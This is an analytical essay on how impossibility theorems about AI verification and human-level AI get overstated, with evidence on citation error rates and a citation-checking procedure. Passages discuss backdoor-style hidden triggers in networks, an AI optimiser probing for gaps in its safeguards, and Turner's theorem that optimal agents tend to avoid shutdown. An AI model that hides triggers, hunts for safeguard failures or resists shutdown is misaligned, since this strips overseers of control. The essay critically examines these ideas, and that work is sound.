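Engineers have been proving things about individual programs for decades. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic C compiler that its developers proved correct in 2005. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions cryptographic libraries and operating systems as other software that people have verified with proof tools.

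AI systems can help write such proofs. Galois reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed a human "project manager". Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

Verified compilers and operating systems refute the claim that Rice's theorem makes real programs unverifiable, but each proof covers only the stated property. For example, a proof that a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't show that the library computes the right answers or that it is safe on larger inputs.

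Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't prevent engineers from verifying a program when they choose both the program and the property to prove. If a proof fails, they can rewrite the code until a proof succeeds, and a verification tool can return "unknown" when it can't settle a question.

Citing verified compilers and libraries as evidence that someone will soon prove an advanced AI safe would also be a stretch. Nobody has an exact definition of "doesn't manipulate people", as there is for "no memory errors". Compilers and libraries also consist of readable code, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. These obstacles are serious, but they don't follow from Rice's theorem, which applies only once safety has been exactly defined.

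### The Ingenia theorem

A more ambitious argument concerns whether machine learning can produce human-like AI at all. In the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have formally proved that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". They add that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build such a system under ideal conditions.

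Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in *n*. She only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same condition.

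The proof depends on a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer has to work out which is true. A 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can always tell the two cases apart, even though they are very different.

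Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat this several times, and keep the best program. If that program beats chance, a good predictor exists, and otherwise there is almost certainly none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

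### A change of distribution

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in van Rooij and colleagues' proof. Dr. Ingenia's method is meant to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". A method could learn very well from human behaviour and still fail on those examples, in which case there would be no contradiction.

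The letter *D* stands both for human behaviour and for any distribution from which a computer can draw samples in polynomial time, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that such a distribution need not have. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly produce words.

The proof works if Dr. Ingenia's task is to learn from any such distribution, which is how the paper's appendix defines it. But the task is then no longer about human-like AI. The proof shows that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

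To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human-like cognition with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs, but researchers trained a network to do that in 2012. A defender might reply that ImageNet is a small, fixed problem, and that intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. Guerzhoy's second example is therefore a task that is easy to learn for images of any size. The proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

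Van Rooij and colleagues also present the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that her task is easier in some ways but may be harder in others. Her method has to work on any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that learning from human behaviour is at least as hard. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a lower bound for the real problem.

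One possible defence is that the proof uses only distributions a computer can sample quickly, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy finds this point implied in the paper and in a social media post by van Rooij, and answers that the restriction still allows many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. Someone could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is partly hard to learn, perhaps because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. They would then have to show that people actually do this for hard enough algorithms, and that the written steps wouldn't reveal the pattern. They would also need a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour, which doesn't exist.

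Guerzhoy argues only that nobody has proved that machine learning can't produce human-level AI, and doesn't claim that it will. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) credits van Rooij and colleagues for writing their argument as a formal proof, because that allowed others to find the gap.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would have less to do with AI safety than the headline suggests. The formal task rewards a program for doing what a person might do, so a chess program that finds moves no human would consider fails the task, however strong it is. A system could therefore be extremely capable, and dangerous, without being human-like in the theorem's sense.

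The step from the theorem to existing systems is also weak. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, and that they only seem human-like because people test them carelessly. But that standard only requires doing slightly better than chance. If behaviours are strings of bits, nearly all of them are gibberish, so a chatbot that answers in ordinary English produces something a person might say far more often than chance. Careful tests may well show that chatbots differ from people in many ways, but that wouldn't mean they perform at chance.

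### From "intractable" to "impossible — ever"

Van Rooij and colleagues describe the result as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". Public accounts made the claim stronger. ScienceBlog's headline, *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, omits "possible in principle" and the restriction to learning from examples. The article also quotes van Rooij using the word "impossible", so the journalists didn't invent it. The Dutch trade publication Computable kept the restriction to machine learning, and told readers that there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level AI that way.

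In *AI and ML*, a post to the Humanist Discussion Group mailing list, a scholar first reported the result as a proof that it is "inherently impossible" to base general AI on machine learning, then corrected this to the paper's own wording. The scholar admitted to not being particularly comfortable with complexity theory and added, "I am unable to find a fault in that proof." The fault lies in what *D* stands for at each end of the proof, not in the deductions, where a cautious reader would look for it.

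### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies impossibility results to alignment. According to the abstract, AI alignment "is founded on a fundamental logical contradiction", and five separate proofs confirm this.

Under Yao's strict definition, a system is perfectly safe only if its output causes zero harm for every possible input. The system's alignment error, ε, is the share of inputs that lead to any harm. A program that gives the same harmless reply to every input is perfectly safe by this definition, and anyone can verify it. Verifying safety becomes difficult only for systems that can do more.

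The verification theorem is sound. It shows that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer, which here is a single harmful input. To prove this, Yao takes a logical formula and builds a system that behaves safely on the inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can check perfect safety for every system.

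Yao argues that settling for a very low error rate doesn't help developers. The paper sets the required rate at one in a billion and places it "squarely within this intractable region" for complex systems. The proof in its appendix doesn't support this, because it only covers tolerances smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, the error rate when a formula is false for just one of its 2ᵐ inputs.

| Input length | Possible inputs | Tolerances the proof covers | Is one in a billion covered? |
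|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | Below 1 in 1,024 | Yes |
| 29 bits | About 537 million | Below 1 in 537 million | Yes |
| 30 bits | About 1.07 billion | Below 1 in 1.07 billion | No |
| 100 bits | About 10³⁰ | Below 1 in 10³⁰ | No |

Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text. At 29 bits or fewer, where the proof does cover Yao's tolerance, a computer could try every input. For longer inputs, it may still be hard to decide exactly whether a system's failure rate is above or below one in a billion, but random testing can give a good estimate. If about three billion random inputs cause no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. This assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use, and that someone can recognise a failure.

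Yao also states a general theorem that any impossibility result for perfect safety carries over to small error rates. Its proof treats the systems with an error of at most ε as a subset of those with a smaller error δ. The larger error limit actually gives the larger set, just as the students who made at most five mistakes include those who made at most one. In the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly sampled simple systems (0.372%) had a hazard rate below 1%. The paper presents this as support for the claim that safe systems make up a share of exactly zero, even though the measured share was above zero.

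The proof that safe networks have "measure zero" fails for a similar reason. Yao shows that a small change to a network's weights can reduce its safety margin. But the margin changes continuously, as Yao states in the proof, so a network with margin to spare stays safe after a small enough change. Another of the theorems uses a count of possible behaviours to show that if only one is safe, safe systems are a vanishingly small fraction of the total. The same count applies to programs that add numbers correctly, but engineers can still build calculators because they don't choose programs at random.

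### Two kinds of worst case

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may not matter in practice. Yao's reply is that an advanced AI is a powerful optimiser that will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason not to rely on a low average failure rate, because a system that fails on one input in a trillion isn't safe if something is looking for that input.

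But the reply concerns the worst input to a given system, while coNP-completeness concerns which systems are hardest to verify. A clever adversary makes it more important to cover every input, but doesn't make a system designed for easy verification harder to verify. A proof that a program is safe on every input already covers any input an attacker might choose.

Someone could deliberately make a system hard to check. Yao describes a system with a hidden trigger based on a cryptographic function, and argues that finding the trigger would mean breaking the cryptography. But the system as constructed behaves catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss this only about once in a million tries. A much rarer trigger would be a problem for testers. It would show that people can hide dangerous behaviour in a network, which is a reason to control who trains it and how,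 but not that ordinary training hides such behaviour.

Yao's practical conclusions are more moderate than the abstract. According to the paper, developers can limit a system's capabilities, accept a risk they can't fully rule out, or look for methods that make systems safe by construction. The discussion section states, "This is not a declaration of impossibility," but a few pages later the paper compares AI development to engineering malpractice.

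### The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment

Gumbau Mezquita defines an "alignment property" more abstractly, as any set containing some but not all computable functions, so "always outputs an even number" qualifies, as does "never harms anyone". The main theorem is that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", which means never making a mistake, always reaching a verdict and doing so in a reasonable time.

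For systems with unlimited inputs, the proof relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems. The paper acknowledges that real computers are finite, and that a computer can check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. In practice, even a small computer has far too many states to search. The paper adds that checking a single finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. It also cites a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety statement holds in every finite configuration. The paper argues that developers need a guarantee covering every configuration, because an AI that rewrites itself could end up in any of them. But a developer who checks each new version before it runs only needs a result for that version.

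The second half of the paper concerns such self-modifying systems. It proves that, for certain ways of rewriting programs, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified.

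This argument again assumes that what can't be proved for every program can't be proved for one. A system could answer every question with "1" in its first version, "2" in its second, and so on. Its behaviour would keep changing, but anyone could prove that no version will ever output a negative number. The paper notes that the theorem no longer applies if developers restrict the permitted changes. It calls this restriction a sacrifice, which is fair, but a developer may be happy to make it.

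For approximate methods, the paper proves that any scheme that looks at a finite set of test inputs can be fooled by a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is true of testing, but the paper extends it to verification in general by arguing that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. That argument overlooks verifiers that read the code. A proof about a program can cover all its inputs without running any of them, just as a proof that *n* + *n* is even covers infinitely many numbers without trying any of them.

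Gumbau Mezquita makes a related argument against scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise stronger AI. The argument is that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks has blind spots, an equally strong one can't be certified either, and debate doesn't escape this dilemma. But debate is meant to help a judge assess one answer at a time, not to certify everything a system might ever do, so the theorem about certification has little bearing on it. A checker can also be much weaker than the system whose answers it checks, as is the small program that checks Claude's proofs.

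The paper's title omits a caveat that appears in its conclusion: whether a particular system ever falls into the gap the theorems describe is "an empirical question about that system's specific behaviour".

### One theorem, opposite conclusions

Writers use the same results to support very different positions. Yao treats the difficulty of verification as a case against alignment through machine learning. Melo and colleagues (2025), according to Gumbau Mezquita, respond to undecidability by favouring provable designs, since developers who restrict AI to finite systems that are guaranteed to halt can in principle check them exhaustively. The title of that paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, mentions only halting, but exhaustive checking is possible because the systems are also finite. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run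 some other program for *n* steps, and output 1 if that program has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The first program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means solving the halting problem for the other program.

Others use hardness results to dismiss advanced AI. In an essay on such arguments, the writer Gwern quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who notes that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, and infers that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". But the theorems don't show that people have an advantage over computers on these problems. A problem that is intractable for every algorithm is also intractable for a human who follows one, and nobody has shown that people can solve the hardest cases another way.

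A similar point weakens the broadest reading of the Ingenia headline. Guerzhoy (2026) observes that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human-level language. If no tractable process can do that, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any means. It doesn't refute a claim about learning from samples of behaviour, since evolution had no such samples.

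### What the theorems rule out

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that some buyers and regulators might want, one that always gives a correct verdict on the safety of any AI system, in any form. A real checker has to cover fewer systems, make occasional errors or sometimes answer "don't know". A regulator who accepts the last option can refuse approval until developers submit a system that the checker can show is safe. Some safe systems will fail to qualify, but no unsafe system will pass if the checker is sound and the definition of safety is right.

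The results about finite tests show that, for any fixed set of tests, some system passes all of them and fails elsewhere. Such a system is more likely to arise if the tests are public or if developers train on them. Evaluators can respond by keeping some tests secret, changing them often, and examining how the system works as well as what it outputs.

Yao's coNP result means that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can check perfect safety for every network. To verify a network, researchers therefore have to exploit its particular structure or train it to have a structure that is easy to check. Hirahara's theorem similarly implies that no fast method learns from every distribution a computer can sample, so any method that learns well does so because its assumptions suit the data.

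## How often sources are misstated, and how misstatements spread

Someone found the misstatements described so far by looking for them, so they can't show how common such errors are. To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose papers or citations by some rule, decide what counts as an error and check every item. Two groups have done this for the claims interpretability researchers make about their own results, and medical researchers have done it for citations since the 1980s.

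### Wording in interpretability papers

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They rated each claim twice on Pearl's causal ladder, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording implied. The wording implied a higher rung than the method could establish in 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5%). Because the claims came from only 50 papers, the margin of error is wide (44% to 63%).

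Most gaps were one rung, typically when authors described an activation-patching result with a word such as "performs". In 12.4% of claims the gap was two rungs, as when authors who had only trained a probe wrote that the model "encodes" a concept. Gaps were almost equally common in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), which suggests that lack of space isn't the main cause. The average gap rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for the seven applied papers, whose authors mostly reported how well a system performed.

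The overall figure depends on how literally one reads the papers and on who codes the claims. Twelve of the gaps rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and without them the rate falls to 47.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, while people wrote the definitions, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then coded all the claims from a fixed prompt. Their rates ran from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large), and Opus 4.5's rate this time was only 41.9%. The seven models' agreement about the strength of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, just below the researchers' target of 0.6.

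The researchers also classified the common word "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding rules put it on the top rung, but their checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, the bottom rung. An author who followed the checklist when describing a probe would still have a two-rung gap under the coding rules.

The pilot shows that readers can read many interpretability claims as stronger than the evidence supports, but it doesn't give the precise share of claims this affects. The researchers didn't test whether the findings were correct, so they ask readers not to cite the gap rate against the findings.

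Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. In their first audit, a single coder examined ten papers, chosen to cover the main methods, and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Five offered a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three separated them only partly. The other two kept them separate, and both were written to expose weaknesses in validation methods.

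In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers using only the abstract and basic details such as the title and venue. They also found no section on assumptions. An abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether the paper has one, so this result adds little to the first audit, although Lin and Liu call it robust. The coders agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time, not much better than chance. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used validation in place of identification, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could also mean that the categories were unclear or that abstracts contain too little to code.

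Their paper also contains a quotation error. It says that Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, an OpenAI model, but "Towards Monosemanticity" studied a much smaller, one-layer model.

Both projects measured how authors word their own results, not how accurately others cite them. A later writer can overstate a cautiously worded paper, or report the evidence correctly even when the abstract overstates it.

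### Error rates in medical citations

The largest body of evidence on citations comes from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical texts with their cited sources, covering about 32,000 citations. An estimated 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way, and 8.0% were seriously wrong, meaning the source didn't support the statement at all. In one early example, authors made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

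The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. It was slightly lower in journals with a higher impact factor (correlation −0.25). Results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The average is therefore a poor guide to the rate in any particular part of medicine.

The average also depends on what researchers count. A paper cites each of its references about 1.6 times on average, so the same errors produce a higher rate when divided by the number of references than by the number of citations. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, estimated a rate of 25.4% from 28 studies, most of which counted references. When they applied their newer method to the same studies, the rate fell to 17.0%. One weakness of the newer method is that they had to estimate the number of citations checked in 22 of the 46 studies,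 which didn't report it. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, also counted citations and found a rate of 14.5%, leaving out indirect citations where the data allowed.

Such a rate reveals little about the kind of error involved, as Mogull's examples show. One paper made a claim about kidney function in people and cited a study of rats with lead poisoning, which had found the opposite. Mogull counts this as major. Another paper reported no link between vitamin A levels in the blood and cancer, but its source had looked only at breast cancer. Mogull counts this as minor, along with other generalisations that leave the meaning largely intact.

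Many of the AI safety examples in earlier sections, like the breast cancer case, extend a result from one model or one type of problem to all models or all problems. A medical audit might record some of these as minor errors, even if the whole argument depended on the broader claim. Raters also agree less about minor errors. Jergas and Baethge found only one study that measured agreement on minor errors separately, and agreement was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

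The share of wrong citations in AI safety could therefore be higher or lower than the roughly 17% found in medicine. AI safety writers rely heavily on preprints and blog posts, and they often cite arguments and theorems rather than patient data.

People can also quote citation error rates as if they applied beyond the field they were measured in. Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, quotes a speech in which Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, said a recent study had shown that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the paper they cite. Schneider identifies the study as Baethge and Jergas's meta-analysis, which covers only medicine.

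### A count made by a language model

Checking citations by hand is slow, and half of the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis covered 235 or fewer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, a conference abstract from the same year, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to check 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited medical articles. For each citation, their software picked out five relevant sentences from the cited article, and Gemini classified the citation as accurate or not. It flagged 981, or 34%, as wrong.

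The researchers had first tried the system on citations that people had already judged. It gave the right verdict 69% of the time and caught 113 of 220 known errors (51%). They don't report how often it flagged correct citations, and the meaning of the 34% depends on this. If *b* is the true share of wrong citations and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

share flagged = 0.51*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives very different answers for different false alarm rates.

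| False alarm rate (*f*) | True share of wrong citations (*b*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 18% |

The system's 69% accuracy on the test narrows this down a little. If between a tenth and a half of the test citations were wrong, the false alarm rate was between about 13% and 29%, and the true error rate in the new sample would be between 22% and 54%. This assumes the system did as well on the new citations as on the test. The test was also uncertain, because the people who judged its citations agreed only weakly on which were accurate (0.31).

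Sarol and colleagues also report that 98 of the 100 articles had been misquoted at least once. The articles averaged 29 citations each in the sample. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the detector would have a better than 99% chance of flagging at least one of 29 correct citations (1 − 0.8²⁹), so it could have produced the 98% figure even if nobody had misquoted anything. The researchers call their results preliminary but say they "confirm the high prevalence" of errors, which results from this detector cannot do.

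### How a misstatement spreads

Error rates treat each citation separately, but writers also learn from one another what a source says. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one claim through the medical literature to see how it gained acceptance. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce and are damaged by β amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped 675 citations between them.

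Only ten of the papers Greenberg analysed for bias had tested whether the protein or its precursors were specifically present in the patients' muscle. Four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, researchers examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28. But the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Greenberg found no paper that refuted the unfavourable results. Other authors simply didn't cite them, and the laboratory behind the four supportive papers neglected two unfavourable papers of its own.

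Misstatements can enter at several points, first when a writer relies on a title or an abstract. Anyone who cites the 2023 debate paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues from its abstract will repeat the claim about verifying alignment, which goes beyond the theorems. Greenberg found a more serious version of this problem in seven papers that cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers. Readers would have assumed that reviewers had seen the methods and data.

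Writers can also copy a citation from another paper without looking at the source. Greenberg examined 37 citations for the more specific claim that the protein appears before other damage to the muscle. Nine of them were to papers that contained nothing about the order of events. Copying would explain this, but so would careless reading or mixed-up references.

Hedges disappear in the same way. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage, though no new experiment had been done to justify dropping the "may".

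The largest effect came from citing reviews as evidence. If a review cites four experiments and 30 later papers cite the review, there are 120 citation chains from those papers back to the experiments. A newcomer who sees 30 papers in agreement may think the evidence is strong, although there are still only four experiments. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains in support of the claim and 28 against it. A single review appeared in 63% of all the chains, and four reviews from one research group together accounted for 95%.

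Even one misreading can spread this way. A study of five patients found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of them, and found the precursor in only a few fibres of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and over the next ten years those three citations became part of 7,848 chains of supportive citations. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals that mentioned the claim, and eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented unsupported statements as fact.

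Greenberg chose a claim he already had reason to examine, so the study doesn't show how often this happens. He did most of the coding himself, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. He examined why people believed the claim, without settling whether it is true.

Other medical literatures show similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network in which only two citations went to an article that questioned whether the operation was effective. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) reviews the idea that some patients who seem addicted to opioids are really seeking relief from undertreated pain. By 2014, 224 articles had discussed this idea, but none had tested it. Only 18 added to it or questioned it, and all of those relied on anecdote or theory.

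### The 1980 letter on opioids

Porter and Jick's five-sentence letter on addiction in hospital patients shows how much readers can miss when they rely on a title. Of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, and Porter and Jick found four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. The title, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, omits that the patients were in hospital and had no history of addiction, both of which the closing sentence mentions.

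Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, anyone who wanted to read the letter had to find the printed issue. It would have been easier to copy the reference from another paper, and some authors probably did.

In a 2017 analysis of the letter's 608 citations, Pamela Leung and colleagues showed how often authors left out the hospital setting. They also found that 72% of the citations used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. One author wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction", CBS News reported. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin went on sale.

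Leung and colleagues believed that this pattern contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. This is plausible, but counting citations can't show what doctors read or why they prescribed a drug. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, accepted the count but doubted that the letter had a profound effect on care by itself. They saw it as typical of how drug companies and others influenced medicine.

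News coverage soon overstated this analysis too. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reported that, according to the researchers, inaccurate accounts of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in opioid prescriptions. The same story quotes the researchers' more careful statement that the citations "contributed" to the crisis.

### What language models change

Conditions on a result can also be lost when a writer asks a language model to summarise the paper. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to check whether the conclusions had become broader. For example, "the drug reduced symptoms in these patients" might become "the drug reduces symptoms".

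Most of the models broadened the conclusions even when the researchers asked them to be accurate. The three worst, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models tested are now out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Some of the changes are normal scientific style, since researchers often use the present tense for results they consider well established.

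Peters and Chin-Yee write that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to overgeneralise than summaries written by people. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85), not a ratio of probabilities. If people overgeneralised in 10% of summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the models did so in about 35%, or three and a half times as often. The models would still do much worse, but a reader who took the sentence literally would overestimate the gap.

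People who misread a paper tend to make different mistakes. But if many writers rely on the same model, they may all repeat the same mistake, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

Language models also invent references. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them. It reported at least 50 more in a sample of 300 submissions to another conference, ICLR 2026. An invented reference suggests the author never opened the source. A reviewer can catch one by searching for the title, but that search won't catch a real paper cited for something it doesn't show.

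Reviewers have less time for either check as conferences grow. NeurIPS received about 9,500 submissions in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025. According to Sarol and colleagues, peer reviewers overlook citation accuracy. Language models might help with the checking, but Baethge and Jergas write in a conference summary of their work, *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, that AI's effect on the problem is uncertain.

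### Authors who object to how others cite them

The clearest public objection in AI safety concerns a theorem about power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues studied agents that choose actions to maximize reward. They proved that, in many environments, most possible reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.

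For example, an agent can go left, where it is switched off, or right, where it can choose among three other final states. If each of the four final states has a random reward, each is equally likely to have the highest. The best state is therefore on the right for 75% of reward functions, and in those cases an agent that always maximises its reward will avoid being switched off.

People have cited the theorem as evidence that advanced AI systems will seek power. But the 75% is a share of all possible reward functions, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy, whereas training produces a network that may not be trying to maximise its reward. Turner has objected on the online forum LessWrong to using the theorem as evidence about trained systems, and has written that he has fantasised about retracting the paper.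 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later proved related results that don't require optimal behaviour, but applying these to a trained system still requires an argument about how training shapes what the system does.

The title probably encouraged the stronger reading. "Optimal policies" has an exact meaning in mathematics, but readers outside the field could take it to mean any very capable AI. "Seek" suggests a motive, although the theorem only describes which actions earn the most reward.

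Other authors try to prevent miscitation by stating in the paper what they don't claim, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. Where they put this statement matters. Joshi and colleagues put their full request about the gap rate in an appendix, but in the main-text sentence that includes "roughly half", they also say that the result doesn't mean the findings are unreliable, so anyone who copies the figure from there will at least have seen the warning.

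Authors aren't neutral judges of how others use their work, and some will object to fair criticism or to a valid inference they hadn't thought of. Turner's objection carries weight because readers can check it against the theorem's assumptions.

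## How to check a citation against its source

Anyone with access to a source can use the procedure below to check a citation to it, whether they are a reader who doubts one sentence, a reviewer with a whole manuscript or an author going over a draft. It doesn't require following every proof or rerunning any experiment, because most stretched citations misrepresent what the source measured or assumed, which authors usually state explicitly.

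### The procedure

1. Write the citing claim as one sentence that begins "The study found" or "The theorem proves". He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, developed this kind of rewriting for automated checkers, but it also helps people. Keep only what the citation is supposed to support, and join separate claims with "and" so that none gets lost. If the writer has added a generalisation or an application, note it separately, because it needs support of its own.

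2. Find the exact passage, table or theorem that would support the sentence. The abstract isn't enough, since that is where authors tend to overclaim. If the passage only cites another paper, go on to that paper. Nakken, Aquilino and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Inaccuracies in Orthopaedic Surgery*, checked 229 citations from one issue of a journal and found that 20 led to a secondary source. They followed those to the original, and three turned out to be inaccurate.

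3. List the scope conditions. For an experiment, these include the model, the data and the setting. For a theorem, they are the definitions and assumptions.

4. Compare the verbs and quantifiers. A source that found "a circuit" doesn't support "the circuit", and "some models" doesn't support "models". Watch for "can" turning into "does", and for "in the worst case" disappearing.

5. Read the limitations, including footnotes and appendices. Searching the document for "only", "assume", "does not" and "future work" finds many of them quickly.

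6. Look for later versions, corrections, replications and follow-up papers, and check which version the writer cited.

7. Grade the match.

Five grades are enough for most purposes. The examples in the table refer to the invented experiment from the first section. In that experiment, a probe distinguished true sentences about geography from false ones in one model, and the team said it had not examined falsehoods the model produced.

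| Grade | What it means | Example of a citing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source backs the sentence as written. | "In one model, a probe separated true from false geography sentences written by researchers." |
| Supported with conditions | The sentence is right once the reader adds conditions that the writer left out. | "Probes can separate true statements from false ones." |
| Motivation only | The source shows that people study the topic, and the sentence claims no more than that. | "Researchers are looking for signs of truth inside language models." |
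| Unsupported | The source doesn't establish the claim. | "Probes can detect when a model is lying." |
| Contradicted | The source states or shows the opposite. | "The team tested its probe on the model's own falsehoods." |

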